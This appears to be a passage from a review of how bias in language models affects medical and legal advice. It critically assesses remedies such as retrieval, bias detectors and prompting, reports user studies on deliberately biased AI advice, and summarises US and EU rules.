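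The medical evidence is more limited. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, built a system in which one copy of a model searches the web and a second combines the results with a collection of expert diagnoses. They tested it on ten emergency cases, varying the patient's race among four in each, and measured how far race moved the correct diagnoses up or down the model's list. The average difference fell from 0.26 places to about 0.16.

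This gain is small, and there was little bias to correct. The researchers had picked DeepSeek V3, which had the best results of five models and showed no significant racial differences on its own. Their instructions also gave the expert collection 90% of the weight. If it contained the ten test cases, the system could have looked up the answers. This test doesn't show whether models can correct one another's bias, because the second agent adds information and doesn't check the first for unfairness. Even if it did, two copies of one model would tend to share the same associations.

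Retrieval is best suited to keeping a model from using withdrawn rules. For example, a model that reads the current kidney guideline before answering has the right formula. Retrieval helps less with biases that guidelines don't mention, such as a model's tendency to see depression more readily in Latino patients.

### Finding stigmatizing language

Huang and colleagues found that models have difficulty recognising the wording that sways them, so a separate detector might help. For *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label 1,015 short passages from notes on births at Mount Sinai in New York as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. They then trained several models on the labels. The best was GatorTron, a clinical model with 345 million parameters, which reached an F1 of 0.96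 on passages it had not seen. It beat Llama models up to 200 times its size that had received only instructions and examples.

On notes from a Boston hospital, however, the detector's F1 was below 0.70. Training on the Boston notes and testing on the New York ones gave 0.71. The researchers attribute the drop to words whose tone changes between specialties. For instance, "poor effort" can be a technical remark about a failed breathing test but a criticism of the patient in a note about back pain. A hospital that bought such a detector would first need its own clinicians to label its notes.

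The detector also looked only at passages containing one of 55 listed terms, so it would miss doubt that a doctor expressed in other words. Landi and colleagues measured detection but not its effect on treatment, and a doctor who sees the flag still has to find out how much pain the patient was in.

### Changing the prompt

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and they can work well on faults that are visible in the text. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes a study in which researchers planted one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, in each of 300 cases. Models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of answers, and a cautionary prompt cut this to 44%.

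The largest recent test for racial bias comes from radiology. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 published cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received either a description of the images or the images. The researchers compared a basic prompt with two others, one asking the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and one asking it to think step by step. They collected 123,552 diagnoses.

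The researchers conclude that the models were biased and that step-by-step prompting may help. Both conclusions are weak. Of 216 comparisons between races, 10 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 11. The researchers chose not to correct for multiple testing. The lowest p-values were about 0.02, so none of the 10 results would have remained significant after correction.

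Including differences by sex, the basic prompt produced ten significant results, the repeated diagnosis four and step-by-step prompting none. Chance alone would produce about five for each prompt. But the comparisons overlap (each model's result for Black men enters three of them), so significant results can easily occur together, which makes a count of zero less surprising. The researchers also didn't test directly whether the gaps were smaller with one prompt than another. The prompts made no significant difference to accuracy.

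### What the remedies cost

Telling a model to be fair can make it overcorrect, as happened in Ahsan and Wallace's cocaine test. Removing the model's internal feature for race barely changed the results in their realistic cases. Anyone who applies either remedy therefore needs to rerun the audit and check the direction of any gap as well as its size.

Hiding the patient's race and sex from the model removes facts that matter for treatment. If the model isn't told that a patient is a woman, it can't recommend the lower dose of zolpidem for her, and if it isn't told that she is pregnant, it can't warn her against taking isotretinoin. Leaving out these details also doesn't reliably hide the patient's group, since Ahsan and Wallace's models picked up signs of race from discharge summaries that seldom mentioned it.

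Equal answers can also be equally bad. A developer could close a gap by undertreating everyone, and fairness tests would show an improvement.

If seven in ten flagged answers are fine, warnings will also lead some patients to reject good advice, and the patients warned most often would be those in the groups the warnings are supposed to protect. A specific warning reduces this risk. The man with the kidney result can recalculate it, but a patient told only that the answer "may reflect racial bias" can do little except trust it less.

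### Do people notice biased advice?

In 2022 Adam and colleagues tested how biased AI advice affects decisions in a mental health emergency. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, participants' decisions did not depend on the race or religion of the person in crisis. The researchers then added recommendations from a model that they had deliberately biased towards calling the police for Black and Muslim men, and both groups followed them. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

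Explanations may do little to protect users from a model's bias. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, and showed some of them predictions from a deliberately biased model that, for example, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73%. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss, even though the highlights often fell on irrelevant areas.

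Later work found similar results for lay users. In a 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people showed no racial preference when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. When the AI favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time.

All three experiments used strong, planted biases. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary GPT-4 instead. Fifty doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and could revise their decisions after consulting the model. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so consulting the model didn't widen the gap. A study of 50 doctors and one scenario can't rule out a modest effect. Still, following a model's advice is often the right decision, and a warning that discouraged doctors from doing so could do harm.

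The experiments reveal little about who would spot a biased answer in practice. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that there is no validated test of whether clinicians or patients can recognise bias in AI output. In the standard questionnaire on digital health skills, which dates from 2006, people rate their own ability. A Dutch study found that these scores did not predict how well people performed.

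### What the law requires

The US rule closest to the problem is section 92.210 of a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in the Federal Register (2024). CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text as it stood in February 2026. The rule forbids health providers and insurers that receive federal money to discriminate through tools that support patient care decisions. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the rule covers even paper flowcharts used in triage.

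The duty to search for tools with an input that measures race clearly covers the old kidney formula. It might miss a language model that recommends weaker treatment after a doctor expresses doubt, because the model has no such input, although the general ban could still apply. The rule binds the hospital, so it doesn't protect a patient who asks a chatbot at home.

A rule change in 2026 also reduced the pressure on hospitals and developers. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI, the federal ban on race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. HHS no longer treats disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that harms one group more, as discrimination under that law. A model that changes its advice because a prompt mentions that the patient is Black might still count as treating patients differently.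 But one that reacts to notes expressing doubt about a patient, which doctors may write more often about Black patients, is a clear case of disparate impact.

HHS has also stopped requiring vendors of certified health software to supply model cards, which are standard descriptions of how a predictive tool works and performs (Yesil, 2026, *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*). The department expects the wider package of cuts to save $1.55 billion. Epic, a large maker of patient-record software, has promised to keep providing the information, but smaller vendors are free to stop. Hospitals will therefore have to do more of their own testing, and few could run an audit large enough to find a gap of a few points.

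The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and correct it (van Bekkum, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, 2024). High-risk uses include emergency triage and helping judges to research and interpret the law. An amendment postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

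The amendment also makes audits easier. The new Article 4a of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a company can't check whether its system treats real patients of different backgrounds differently.

Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules because their developers don't intend them for those uses. Since August 2026 the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. In effect, this makes part of the general disclaimer compulsory.

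Court rules on AI mostly address invented citations, but some mention bias. A rule that California's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a written policy. The policy must forbid using AI to discriminate unlawfully, and must require staff and judges to take reasonable steps to check the output and remove biased content. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales warns that answers from language models will reflect biases in their training data, and refers judges to their existing handbook on equal treatment. In US federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing certify that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports their position, so they are responsible for relying on an overruled case even if a chatbot suggested it. A father who asks a chatbot what share of his children's time to seek, and never hires a lawyer,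 has no lawyer responsible for checking the answer.
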